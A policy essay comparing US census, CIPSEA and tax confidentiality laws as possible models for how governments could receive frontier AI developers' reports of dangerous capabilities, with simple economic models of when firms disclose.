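# Use-Restricted Data Firewalls: What Census and Tax Confidentiality Suggest for Reporting Dangerous AI Capabilities

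## What is a use-restricted data firewall?

A use-restricted data firewall is a set of legal and organisational rules that prevents data collected for one purpose from being used for another, especially enforcement against the party that supplied it. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks households and companies for facts that a tax inspector or prosecutor would like to have, but federal law forbids it to pass them on. Statisticians defend this restriction on practical grounds, arguing that people who fear their answers might be used against them will misreport or omit information, making the totals wrong.

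Governments now face a version of this problem with artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are usually the first to learn that a model can do something dangerous. Governments want to hear about it early, but they can also use what they hear to punish the developer or restrict the model, which gives developers a reason to say less. A census-style wall is harder to use as a remedy here than in statistics, because a statistician needs only totals, while a warning about a dangerous model is useful mainly because it names the model.

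### Why the developer knows first

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had been testing an unreleased model called Astra for a few days and had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. At that point, OpenAI was promising future testing by government agencies.

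Such a conclusion rests on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attacking computer systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, describes some examples. The company ran Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it assembled a new set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine.

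An evaluation of this kind produces scores, transcripts, sometimes working attack code, and a judgement about whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later with added safeguards.

OpenAI published these findings itself rather than concealing them. Later the same month, the company confirmed that it would not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In both cases, though, the information originated inside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a general condition in which developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models performed on internal tests, but much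 of that information never reaches policymakers.

Government institutes and independent groups also test models before release, but they depend on the developer for the model, information about it and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of this dependence. Most outside testers get "black-box" access, which lets them put questions to the model and read its output but not look at its internal workings or retrain it. Some dangerous abilities show up only with deeper access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but two outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. When the evaluation group METR wanted to know whether its findings fitted OpenAI's internal results, OpenAI gave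 it an attestation that they did not conflict.

In the United States, the main government tester is a centre in the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, and every major American developer had agreed to take part, Tom's Hardware reported. Participation is voluntary, but the newest agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A developer that opened an unreleased model to federal testers that week could reasonably wonder whether the results would one day be used to block it.

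Little has happened since to settle the question. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so the public cannot check what it allows the government to do with test results. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff of the testing centre, nominally an independent division, were informally answering to a White House office. Washington also asked developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

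Developers commit only loosely to telling governments about dangerous capabilities. A review of their safety policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), quotes one company that will only "aim to" share information with the authorities when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that companies may not want to hand over evidence that their internal safety practices are weak. Some state laws now require certain reports, but a legal requirement does not by itself ensure that a report is complete.

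### A simple case

Suppose a paper manufacturer receives a mandatory government survey asking for output, sales and payroll at each mill. The true figures would help an antitrust regulator show that the company and its rivals had divided up the market. The regulator could ask the statistical agency for the form, but a firewall would require the agency to refuse, so the regulator would see only the published total for the industry.

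The firewall only stops the regulator from getting a company's information through the survey. The agency's own staff still know which company sent which form, because they need to chase missing returns and query odd numbers. The regulator also keeps its other powers, so it can still open an investigation, question witnesses and demand the company's sales ledgers.

Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, describe a similar case in Washington in the first decade of the twentieth century. Congress had placed the Census Bureau in the same department as the new Bureau of Corporations, which investigated large companies. The department's secretary ordered the census director to open manufacturers' returns to the investigators. The director refused, because the bureau had collected the returns under a pledge of secrecy. The dispute went up to the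 cabinet, which sided with the director. Congress then put the principle into the 1909 law for the next census, which said the bureau could use a manufacturer's information "only for the statistical purposes for which it is supplied".

Congress extended this protection to individuals only in 1929, after businesses already had it (Wood 2026, *The (Real and Imagined) Bounds of Statistical Purpose*). The first firewall therefore protected companies with something to hide from regulators, which makes the comparison with AI developers closer than it first appears.

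### Four protections that are easy to confuse

Officials and companies often speak of "confidential" reporting as if the word covered everything a nervous respondent might want. It covers one part.

Confidentiality limits who may see information. American freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and agencies use this exemption to refuse public requests for company data, according to the National Academies Press volume on statistical data. The exemption keeps a firm's figures from journalists and competitors, but it does not stop the agency that holds the figures from reading them and opening a case.

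A use restriction limits what people who are allowed to see information may do with it. The 1909 clause is the standard example. A census clerk could read a mill's return and add it to a total but could not send a tip to the Bureau of Corporations. The same section of the law also imposed confidentiality, by barring anyone except sworn census employees from examining individual returns. Most firewalls combine the two, which is probably why people treat them as the same thing.

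Evidentiary privilege keeps a document or communication out of legal proceedings. In the 1970s, a statute gave this protection to research information at the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, a federal agency that funded research on crime. Copies of identifiable information were immune from legal process, and no court could admit them as evidence without the consent of the person concerned. A firewall can lack this protection. In 1961, in a dispute arising from a government antitrust case against the St. Regis Paper Company, the Supreme Court ruled that confidentiality did not cover copies of census forms the company had kept in its own files. Congress changed the law the following year to restore confidentiality. Privilege may still leave a gap, because an investigator who has read a privileged document can use it to find other evidence, which lawyers call derivative use.

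Immunity for the underlying conduct is the broadest protection, because the respondent cannot be punished for what they reported even if the authorities later prove it independently. Criminal lawyers call this transactional immunity when a witness receives it for crimes described in testimony. Census confidentiality never gave manufacturers this protection, so a company that had fixed prices could still face an antitrust case built on other evidence.

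The differences matter for an AI developer. Suppose it reports that its new model can break into hardened systems and that, for a month, too many employees had access to the model. Confidentiality would keep the report from rivals and hackers. A use restriction would stop the office that received the report from starting an enforcement action based on it. A privilege would stop a plaintiff from using the report as evidence in court. Only immunity would excuse the month of poor security, and one can favour the other protections while opposing immunity.

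### Functional separation

In *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), its report to President Carter, the federal Privacy Protection Study Commission named the principle behind these walls "functional separation". It means keeping the use of information about a person for research or statistics apart from its use in making a decision about that person. Administrators may give statisticians identifiable data, under safeguards and where there is a real need, but statisticians should pass data back only as totals or in anonymous form.

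The commission thought that existing law protected people poorly, and it pointed to a recent dispute as evidence. Another part of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had asked the National Center for Health Statistics for identifiable family-planning records, to check whether clinics were obtaining proper consent for sterilisations. The center refused, citing its statute. The same statute allowed the secretary of the department to overrule the center, but the secretary did not. The commission concluded that a promise that depended on an official's discretion was too weak, particularly when the request came from the official's own department. It asked Congress to write the rule into law and to let people sue when someone broke it.

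Its proposed statute allowed exceptions to confidentiality. A researcher could disclose what was necessary to prevent continuing or imminent physical injury to someone. Other exceptions covered investigations of the researchers themselves, audits that Congress had authorised, and transfers to the National Archives.

Current US law extends this idea to organisations as well as individuals, who were the commission's only concern. *Deciphering & Interpreting "For Statistical Purposes"* (Keller and Hawes, 2023) defines a statistical purpose as the description or analysis of groups without identifying the people or organisations in them. Regulatory and law enforcement uses of identifiable data are nonstatistical. A proposed White House order in the Federal Register (1996) offered two places for the firewall, either around an agency that does only statistics or between functions inside a single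 agency. Any government that wanted one office to receive AI reports and another to enforce AI rules would face the same choice.

The commission's reasoning is hard to apply to AI. Under its proposed test, an inquiry counts as research, and its respondents can be promised a firewall, only if it gains nothing from identifying particular individuals. A report that a specific model can attack power grids fails that test, because the official who reads it will want to know whose model it is and who can use it. The exception for imminent injury would let an urgent warning through, but the commission meant it for rare emergencies in studies of ordinary life. Emergencies may be the usual reason for reporting dangerous capabilities, and an exception that applies to most reports would remove most of the firewall's protection.

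### Candor and completeness

According to the commission, the theory behind confidentiality is that responses will be "more candid and complete" if people believe the information will not later be used against them. Candor is the truthfulness of what a respondent reports, and completeness is the share it reports of what it knows and was asked for.

Suppose a government asks a developer for the results of every dangerous capability evaluation on a new model, and the developer has run ten. If it reports only six but describes them accurately, the report is fully candid but 60% complete. If it reports all ten but describes a working attack as a partial one, the report is complete but not candid. An outside tester with good access can catch a false result by repeating the test. Catching a missing result is harder, because the tester has to know that the test took place, and an attestation of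 the kind METR received is weak evidence of that. Neither measure covers tests that the developer decided not to run.

Whether AI reporting should borrow from the census depends on three questions. Do people and firms disclose more, or more truthfully, when a firewall protects them? How do firewalls fail, and who breaches them? And can any firewall work for a report that is useful mainly because it identifies the model and the company behind it?

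## How do census and tax laws build the wall?

American law uses two firewall designs. Census law bars anyone from using a company's answers for enforcement, except to punish refusals and lies in the census itself. Tax law lets the agency that collects returns use them to pursue tax evasion, but restricts what it can share with the rest of government. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) extends the census design to any federal agency that collects data under a pledge to use it only for statistics.

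### The census: a duty to answer and a ban on other uses

Companies cannot opt out of the economic census, which the Census Bureau takes every five years. Section 224 of Title 13 of the U.S. Code, the title that governs the census, covers anyone who owns, runs or represents a business and fails to answer its questions "completely and correctly". Refusing costs up to $500, and a wilfully false answer up to $10,000. Until 1976 a court could also impose prison, up to 60 days for a refusal and a year for a lie. (The fines given here are the figures in the individual sections. A general sentencing law allows higher ones for many federal offences.)

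Congress limited this compulsion. A survey taken between censuses carries penalties only if its questions resemble those of a full census and an official has published certified reasons for asking them. A new survey also needs 30 days' public notice. Business surveys that the bureau runs more than once a year carry no penalties, so answering a monthly survey of shops is voluntary.

Companies are legally required to answer the economic census, so if Congress needed the wall at all, it was to get true and full answers rather than to make companies take part. A $10,000 fine is a weak deterrent for a manufacturer whose honest answer might help start an antitrust case worth millions.

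The wall is in Section 9 of the same title of the U.S. Code. Neither the secretary of commerce nor anyone else in the department may use the information for any purpose "other than the statistical purposes for which it is supplied", a phrase that descends from the 1909 law. They also may not publish it in a form that identifies a particular person or establishment, or let anyone except sworn staff examine individual reports.

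The restriction on use matters more than it first appears to, because section 9, read literally, lets sworn staff from anywhere in the Department of Commerce see census returns. When Congress consolidated the older census statutes in 1954, the drafters replaced references to the Census Office with references to the whole department. The department also enforces export controls and houses the government's main AI testing centre. A sworn export official could therefore read a chipmaker's return for a statistical study but could not use it to open a case.

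Section 9 binds the secretary as well, so the secretary cannot overrule the statisticians, as the statute in the family-planning dispute would have allowed.

The words "any purpose" seem to cover derivative use inside the department, though the section does not mention it. A clerk who tips off a regulator based on a return has used that return, even if the regulator never sees it.

In 1962, after the St. Regis case, Congress added protection for the copies of census reports that companies keep. No government body except the secretary, in running the census, may demand these copies. They are immune from legal process, and nobody may use them as evidence or for any other purpose in a judicial or administrative proceeding without the company's consent. The protection therefore applies to courts and private plaintiffs as well as officials, but it covers only the report, not the ledgers used to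 prepare it. An AI reporting law that borrowed the clause would have to specify whether the protected "report" includes the test transcripts attached to it.

Section 8 of Title 13 of the U.S. Code bars the use of information "furnished under this section" to the detriment of a respondent, except in prosecuting census offences. The ban is narrower than it sounds because it covers only what the bureau gives out under section 8, namely certified copies of a respondent's own report and tables that reveal nobody's individual answers. It covered more before 1976, when the secretary could also supply data from the population, farm and housing schedules to state governors and courts. Congress removed that discretion and kept the ban.

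The test under section 9 is the official's purpose, while the test under section 8 is the effect on the respondent. For AI reporting, the section 8 test would be much stricter. A developer suffers a detriment whenever a government restricts its model, even purely for public safety, so a ban on detriment would rule out such restrictions, which are the reason a warning is worth having.

Section 214 of Title 13 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for current and former census staff to publish or communicate protected information, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. In 1976 Congress raised the maximums from two years and $1,000 and redefined the offence. Before then, staff committed the crime only if they disclosed information without written authority from the secretary or another authorised official, so a superior's signature could remove criminal liability. The offence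 now covers any disclosure that section 9 prohibits. However, an official who uses a return for the wrong purpose but tells nobody breaks section 9 without committing the offence in section 214.

Section 9 has been fairly stable. Five acts have amended it since 1954. The 1962 act strengthened it, and each of the other four added an exception, such as one that lets local officials help check address lists. The exceptions support the census or other statistical work, and none gives regulators access to the data.

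### CIPSEA: the same design for other agencies

Congress passed CIPSEA in 2002 and re-enacted it with additions in January 2019. In the law's findings, Congress said that people and organisations answering statistical surveys had "varying degrees of legal protection", depending on which agency was asking. It also asserted that declining trust in confidentiality pledges makes statistics less accurate and less complete. Congress cited no data for this second finding, which records what legislators believed.

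The act's central provision is section 3572 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Confidential information protection*. It covers data that an agency acquired under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes. The agency's staff may use the data only for those purposes. They may disclose it in identifiable form for another purpose only if the respondent gives informed consent, the agency head approves and no other law forbids it.

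A statistical agency therefore has to make its pledge before it collects data. If it wants to use some of the data for other purposes, it must keep that data distinct and warn the public beforehand. Respondents then know which rules apply when they decide what to say, or whether to answer a voluntary survey.

CIPSEA, in section 3561 of the U.S. Code, broadly defines a nonstatistical purpose to include regulation, law enforcement and any other use of identifiable data that affects a particular respondent's rights, privileges or benefits. Data is identifiable if someone could reasonably infer the respondent's identity, even indirectly, so a company's data remains identifiable after its name is deleted if the other details reveal which company it is.

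The definition excludes helpful uses as well as hostile ones. An official would break the rule by using survey answers either to award a company a grant or to fine it. Under this definition, an AI office could not act on a developer's report even to help that developer secure its model, at least without the developer's consent. A government that wanted to allow help but forbid punishment would need different wording.

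The same definition classes the release of pledged data under the Freedom of Information Act as a nonstatistical purpose, so the general ban covers it. Respondents therefore do not have to rely on an official to judge whether a particular figure is a trade secret.

People outside the agency, including university researchers, contractors and staff of other governments, can work with confidential data as "agents". They must agree in writing to obey the laws that protect it. Agents who analyse the data must do only statistical work under the agency's control. Contractors who build or maintain the systems that store it can also qualify. This arrangement would be useful for AI because a statistical office would probably lack the staff to interpret a cyber evaluation and would need outside specialists.

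An employee or agent who wilfully discloses protected data faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The maximum fine is much higher than the one for the census offence in section 214, but this offence is harder to prove. Prosecutors must show that the person knew the law prohibited disclosing that specific information, which section 214 does not require.

Section 3564 makes an exception to the wall for false answers. An agency may give pledged data to law enforcement to prosecute someone for submitting false statistical information, if another statute penalises the submission and no other federal law forbids the transfer. This favours honest answers, because a company can lose its protection by reporting a false figure to hide an incriminating fact, but not by reporting the fact truthfully. However, the exception mentions only false information, so it gives an agency no clear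 way to pursue a company that leaves something out.

Unlike Title 13, CIPSEA creates no duty to answer, so a response is mandatory only if the law behind a particular survey requires it. CIPSEA also lacks Title 13's 1962 clause on retained copies. When a survey is protected by CIPSEA alone, the confidentiality promise covers the agency's copy of a company's answers but not the copy in the company's own files.

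The act does let the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics share some identifiable business data, but only for statistical purposes and under a written agreement. The agreement must specify the data, the purposes, who may examine the data and the security procedures. If the law required companies to report the data and they weren't told it might be shared, the agency must publish the terms and allow at least 60 days for comment. Staff at the receiving agency face the same penalties for disclosure as those at the agency that collected the data. Congress's findings cite an earlier law on sharing data about foreign-owned companies, which expanded coverage from 135 industries to more than 800 without asking companies for more information.

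A statistical agency usually sits inside a department that has other goals, so section 3563 of CIPSEA also requires each agency to protect the "exclusive statistical use" of the responses it receives, and requires the heads of other agencies to support it. The White House Office of Management and Budget turned these duties into a detailed rule, part 1321 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which took effect in December 2024. The budget office can amend or repeal the rule through ordinary rulemaking, but the statute's ban on nonstatistical use would remain in force until Congress repealed it.

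The European Union sets up a similar wall in a single law, Regulation 223/2009. Its definition of statistical confidentiality bans non-statistical use of data, whether an office got the data from the respondent or from another authority's records. National statistical offices and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, may use confidential data collected for European statistics only for statistical purposes, unless the respondent has unambiguously consented to another use. Member states set most of the penalties for a breach, so they vary by country. The European Parliament and the Council can amend the regulation, and in 2024 they gave statistical offices more access to data held by private companies.

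### Tax: a collector that also enforces

Tax reporting is compulsory, with much heavier penalties than the census. Wilfully failing to file a return is punishable by up to a year in prison, and wilfully filing a false one by up to three. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which is part of the Treasury, uses returns to audit the taxpayers who filed them, demand more money and refer suspected crimes for prosecution.

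Section 6103 of Title 26 imposes no functional separation when returns are used for "tax administration", which it defines to include enforcement and litigation. Treasury staff whose duties require returns for this purpose may inspect them without a written request, and Justice Department lawyers can see them for tax cases.

The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information* section makes tax information secret by default, so an official who wants it must find an exception in the statute. "Return information" includes a taxpayer's name and income, whether the IRS has audited the taxpayer or plans to, and almost anything else the agency has gathered about what the taxpayer may owe.

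Tax confidentiality has many exceptions. State tax agencies can obtain returns for their own tax work, and a shareholder with at least 1% of a company can ask to see the company's return. The chairs of the three congressional tax committees can request any return, although a committee must meet in closed session to receive one that identifies a taxpayer. The president can also request a return, but must personally sign the request, name the taxpayer and give a specific reason. Each quarter the president must report most such requests to the congressional Joint Committee on Taxation.

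#### Crimes that have nothing to do with tax

When federal investigators want tax information for an ordinary criminal case, the conditions for access depend on where the IRS got it. Congress set the strongest protection for information that taxpayers, or people acting for them, gave the IRS.

To see that information, investigators need a court order under section 6103(i)(1). A senior prosecutor must authorise the application, and a federal judge or magistrate judge decides it without hearing from the taxpayer. The judge must find reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime and that the return is or may be relevant to it. The investigators must want the return only for a federal criminal investigation or proceeding about that crime, and must have no other reasonable way of getting the information. (Cases of missing or exploited children have somewhat looser rules.)

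Information the IRS gets from other sources, such as a bank, is easier to obtain. Section 6103(i)(2) requires only a written request from the head of an agency or a listed senior law-enforcement official. The request must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the legal authority for the investigation and the specific reasons why the information may be relevant. If it does, the IRS generally has to comply. Only staff "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information, and they may use it only for that case.

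Names and addresses fall under the looser rule, even though most taxpayers supply their own, because for this purpose the statute does not treat a taxpayer's identity (name, mailing address and taxpayer number) as information the taxpayer supplied. An agency can obtain it without going to a judge. This provision later became central to litigation over immigration enforcement.

The IRS may also volunteer information. It can write to the head of another agency about possible evidence of a federal crime, but it may not pass on anything the taxpayer supplied except the taxpayer's identity. That limit does not apply when someone faces imminent danger of death or physical injury. The IRS may then disclose whatever return information it needs to alert federal or state law enforcement, though it is not required to.

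Tax law is a closer model for AI than census law in one respect, because it protects what people report about themselves more strongly than what inspectors uncover. A legislature could require a court order before other agencies see a developer's own account of its model, and set lighter conditions for sharing what government testers find on their own.

Tax confidentiality law protects information less once it has left the IRS. Investigators who lawfully obtain a return may follow its leads in the case for which they requested it, so the law allows derivative use at that stage. If a court admits tax information in violation of the law's evidence rules, that error alone is not grounds for overturning a conviction on appeal.

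#### Penalties, lawsuits and a growing list

The criminal penalties for disclosing tax returns resemble those for census staff, and Congress wrote both in October 1976. Under section 7213 of the Internal Revenue Code, an official who wilfully discloses a return commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. A convicted federal employee also loses their job. Section 7213A, added in 1997, makes it a crime to look at a return without authority, punishable by up to one year in prison. It covers an employee who looks up a neighbour's income and tells nobody, whereas the census law, section 214 of Title 13, covers only information that someone passes on.

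Taxpayers can also sue, a right that neither Title 13 nor CIPSEA expressly provides. Section 7431 makes the federal government liable when one of its employees knowingly or negligently discloses or inspects a return without authority. The taxpayer can recover $1,000 for each violation or the actual damages, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages if the employee acted wilfully or with gross negligence. The government is not liable if the employee misread section 6103 in good faith, which is a generous defence because the section is so complicated.

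A right to sue is of little use to someone who cannot find out what happened. In March 2015 a U.S. House committee approved the *Taxpayer Knowledge of Investigations Act*, citing hearings on the victims of unauthorised disclosure. The tax code now lets the Treasury tell people who report misuse of their own returns whether it opened an investigation, confirmed a violation or took action.

Congress keeps adding to the list of recipients. More than 20 laws have amended section 7213 since 1976, many of them to extend its penalties to people who had gained access under a new exception. By February 2026 the U.S. Code allowed disclosures to prison officials, tribal child-support agencies, and the State Department, so that it could revoke the passports of people with serious tax debts. A rule made of a default and a list of exceptions is easy to adjust, and each new exception looks small beside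 the existing ones.

Statistical agencies are also on the list. If the secretary of commerce asks in writing, the IRS must give the Census Bureau the returns it needs for statistical work. The bureau may release the information only in anonymous form, so it cannot pass on tax data as a lead. The list includes the Bureau of Economic Analysis, for corporate data, but not the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Because CIPSEA leaves section 6103 intact, its three-agency arrangement does not by itself allow the Census Bureau to share tax records with the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

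### The three regimes compared

The choice of design would determine which officials could use an AI developer's report against it. Under a tax-style wall, the AI regulator could use the report to fine the developer or restrict its model, while antitrust prosecutors would need a court order to see it. A census-style wall would prevent both the regulator and the prosecutors from using the report against the developer.

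| | Census (Title 13) | CIPSEA (Title 44) | Tax (Title 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty to report** | Companies must answer the economic census and some other surveys | None of its own; any duty comes from the law behind the survey | People and companies that meet the filing rules must file returns |
| **Permitted users** | Sworn Commerce Department staff, plus a few recipients named in law | The agency's staff and agents; three agencies may share business data | Treasury staff with tax duties, Justice Department tax lawyers and a long list of others |
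| **Permitted uses** | Statistics, and prosecution of census offences | Statistics, and prosecution of false answers; others need the respondent's consent | Tax administration, including enforcement, and the purposes listed in the statute |
| **Derivative use** | Staff may not pass on leads; regulators may find the same facts elsewhere | Same, but with no protection for the company's own copy | Lawful recipients may follow leads within the case for which they asked |
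| **Penalties for misuse** | Up to 5 years and $5,000 for disclosure | Up to 5 years and $250,000 for knowing, wilful disclosure | Up to 5 years and $5,000 for disclosure; up to 1 year and $1,000 for unauthorised inspection; dismissal of federal employees |
| **Remedy for the respondent** | No express right to damages | No express right to damages | Suit for damages under section 7431 |
| **Who can change the rule** | Congress | Congress; the White House budget office writes the detailed rules | Congress, which often adds exceptions |

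## Why might a wall make a firm more candid?

A firm that finds something bad in its own product has to weigh how much reporting it would hurt the firm against how much staying silent might. A wall reduces the risk that officials will use the report against the firm. The small model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this could matter.

### A model of one report

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can break into hospital networks, and the government has asked developers to report such findings. The developer reports if

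**b + sP > qL + r**

The left side holds the reasons to report. The benefit of reporting is b, which might be government help in fixing the problem. The chance that the finding surfaces anyway, perhaps through a whistleblower or an outside tester, is s, and the penalty for concealing it is P, so the expected penalty for silence is sP.

The right side contains the firm's reasons to keep quiet. The breach probability, q, is the firm's estimate of the chance that someone will use the report against it despite the wall. L is the loss if that happens. The last term, r, covers harms that a wall does not affect, such as a leak to the press, a rival learning too much, or alarm among customers and investors.

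Let b = 1, s = 0.2, P = 20, L = 30 and r = 2, all in millions of dollars except s, which is a probability. The left side is then 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5. If the developer expects a 50% chance of a breach (q = 0.5), the right side is 0.5 × 30 + 2 = 17, and the developer stays silent. If it expects a 5% chance, the right side falls to 3.5, and it reports. The two sides are equal at q = 0.10, so in this example the wall is reliable enough to make the developer report if it thinks the chance of a breach is below 10%.

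The threshold depends on what the firm has found. If a worse finding would cost the firm 100 instead of 30, the firm would report it only if q were below 3%. With a 5% chance of breach, the firm would report the lesser finding and hide the worse one, unless the penalty for concealment rose with the seriousness of the finding.

Real firms can also report a finding but play it down. A vague report is poor evidence, so it reduces L, and officials would find it harder to prove that a firm had played down a finding than that it had said nothing. A credible wall also weakens the temptation to be vague, because the firm has less to fear from what it reports.

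### Old reports and new governments

The probability of a breach grows with the time a government keeps a report. Suppose the wall has a 2% chance of failing in any one year. The chance of at least one failure over n years is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Over five years that is about 9.6%, just under the threshold, so the firm reports. Over ten years it is about 18.3%, so the firm stays silent, even though the yearly risk hasn't changed.

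Deleting old data can therefore encourage candor as much as strengthening the law. A government that wanted to keep reports for ten years would have to cut the yearly risk from 2% to about 1% to stay under the threshold. Alternatively, it could leave the risk at 2% and promise to delete identifiable reports after five years, provided that firms believed the promise and the deletion covered backups and contractors' copies. But officials could then no longer compare a developer's new model with its old ones, or prove later that an old report was false. Deletion also helps less if old reports become harmless on their own, for instance because the developer has retired the model or the time limit for bringing a case has passed.

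A statute cannot reduce the yearly risk to nothing, because governments have a commitment problem. A government gains by promising restraint before a firm reports. Once it has the report, it no longer needs the promise to get it, and using the information becomes tempting. A government that needs more reports next year has a reason to keep its word, because a breach would stop other firms from reporting. But its successor may have different priorities and feel no obligation to honour a promise it did not make. No Congress can stop a later one from repealing the census and CIPSEA protections.

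Environmental regulators face a related problem. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, note that a regulator may threaten costly random audits to make firms disclose, then find it cheaper in the short run not to carry them out, which weakens its threats in later years. They also describe a 1995 US Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduced fines for firms that found, disclosed and promptly fixed their own violations. The policy was only a guideline for prosecutors' discretion and settlement talks, and industry thought it did not go far enough. It also excluded violations that had caused or might cause "serious harm".

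Even without such an exclusion, the more serious a report is, the more tempted a government will be to break its promise. It might easily refrain from acting on a report of a minor flaw, but would find that much harder with a report that a model could shut down a power grid. Developers can foresee this, so q and L are both likely to be high for the worst findings, and a wall will probably encourage developers to disclose minor findings more than major ones.

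Criminal penalties make officials less likely to break the promise, which reduces q. A right to damages, like the one taxpayers have, reduces L by compensating the firm after a breach. A later government could repeal both of these safeguards, but it could not reverse the deletion of the data.

### When silence gives the firm away

Governments would not need a wall if silence looked suspicious enough to make firms disclose. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they conclude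 that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to give the true number. Economists call this process unravelling, because each seller with more apples than buyers would otherwise assume has a reason to disclose, until no seller gains by staying silent.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, extends the idea to what he calls persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, such as a regulator. The regulator assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the firm discloses everything. This result depends on the regulator being able to tell when something is missing, which in effect means being able to check the firm's claim that it has reported everything it knows.

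AI regulators can rarely treat a developer's silence as a sign of bad results. If they knew that every developer had run a standard test, developers would have reason to disclose their scores, because withholding one would look like failing. But regulators cannot infer anything from silence about a test they have never heard of. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the available facts. The seller then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better. An AI office with a small staff and hundreds of test results to read would be in much the same position.

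Suspicion is also a poor substitute for a report. An official who guesses from a developer's silence that its model is dangerous still does not know which systems the model can attack, and so cannot warn the people who run them.

Grossman's argument also assumes that disclosure has no downside for the firm. When it does, silence becomes ambiguous, because the firm may be protecting its business. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this for AI labs. A lab has proof that its model is dangerous and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders patch their systems, but a rival may take it as a sign that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. Labs with the most valuable leads lose the most when rivals speed up, so they stay silent more often. In a worked example with invented numbers, 18% of advanced labs with a dangerous finding publish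 it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones.

Ding then adds a confidential channel to defenders that the rival cannot observe. With this channel, about 31% of the advanced labs and about 33% of the others report, either publicly or confidentially. The chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%. The channel reduces r, the harm that comes from rivals, and does not affect enforcement. A use restriction alone would not reduce that harm, so an AI wall would also need confidentiality.

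Ding's model also gives a reason for caution about raising b. Larger rewards for public warnings produce more warnings but also make the rival more likely to respond to each one. Without the confidential channel, the warnings in Ding's example reduce accident risk when rewards are moderate but increase it when rewards are high.

### Lower penalties for owning up

A government can also let enforcers see the report but punish the firm less for what it admits. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount has to be. In their basic model, people who have broken a rule report it if the penalty for reporting is no greater than the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. If that chance is 20% and the fine is $20 million, they will report for any penalty up to $4 million. A penalty of exactly $4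 million deters violations as well as before, because violators expect to pay the same whether or not they report. The government also saves the cost of investigating those who have confessed. People who dislike risk benefit too, because they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

In the reporting model, a discount reduces the loss L, while a wall reduces q. Suppose the regulator reads and acts on every report, so that q = 1. The developer then reports only if L is below 3, so a discount would have to cut the original loss of 30 by more than 90%. A wall with a 10% chance of breach would lower the expected loss to 3 even if L stayed at 30.

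The discount is attractive for AI because officials can act on the report at once. But they can discount only penalties, so a smaller fine will not reassure a developer that mainly fears the government will block its model.

Kaplow and Shavell's scheme also relies on a real chance of detection, because without one nobody would confess and pay even a small penalty. They show that in their model some enforcement is always worth its cost once people can report themselves. In a version with many kinds of violation, the authority most often examines those who say they have done nothing wrong, and it never examines those who admit to the most harmful acts. An AI regulator following this logic would first audit the developers that reported no dangerous findings.

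They also explain why people may keep quiet anyway. Governments often offer too small a discount for coming forward, some violators underestimate the penalty or their chance of being caught, and others know they are unlikely to be detected. A developer that uses a dangerous model only inside the company may well belong to the last group.

### The incentive not to test

A firm can avoid the dilemma by not looking for problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe a costly environmental review in which the Coors Brewing Company in Colorado discovered that beer spilled in manufacturing was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed the results, and the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines. The department would never have known about the emissions without the review.

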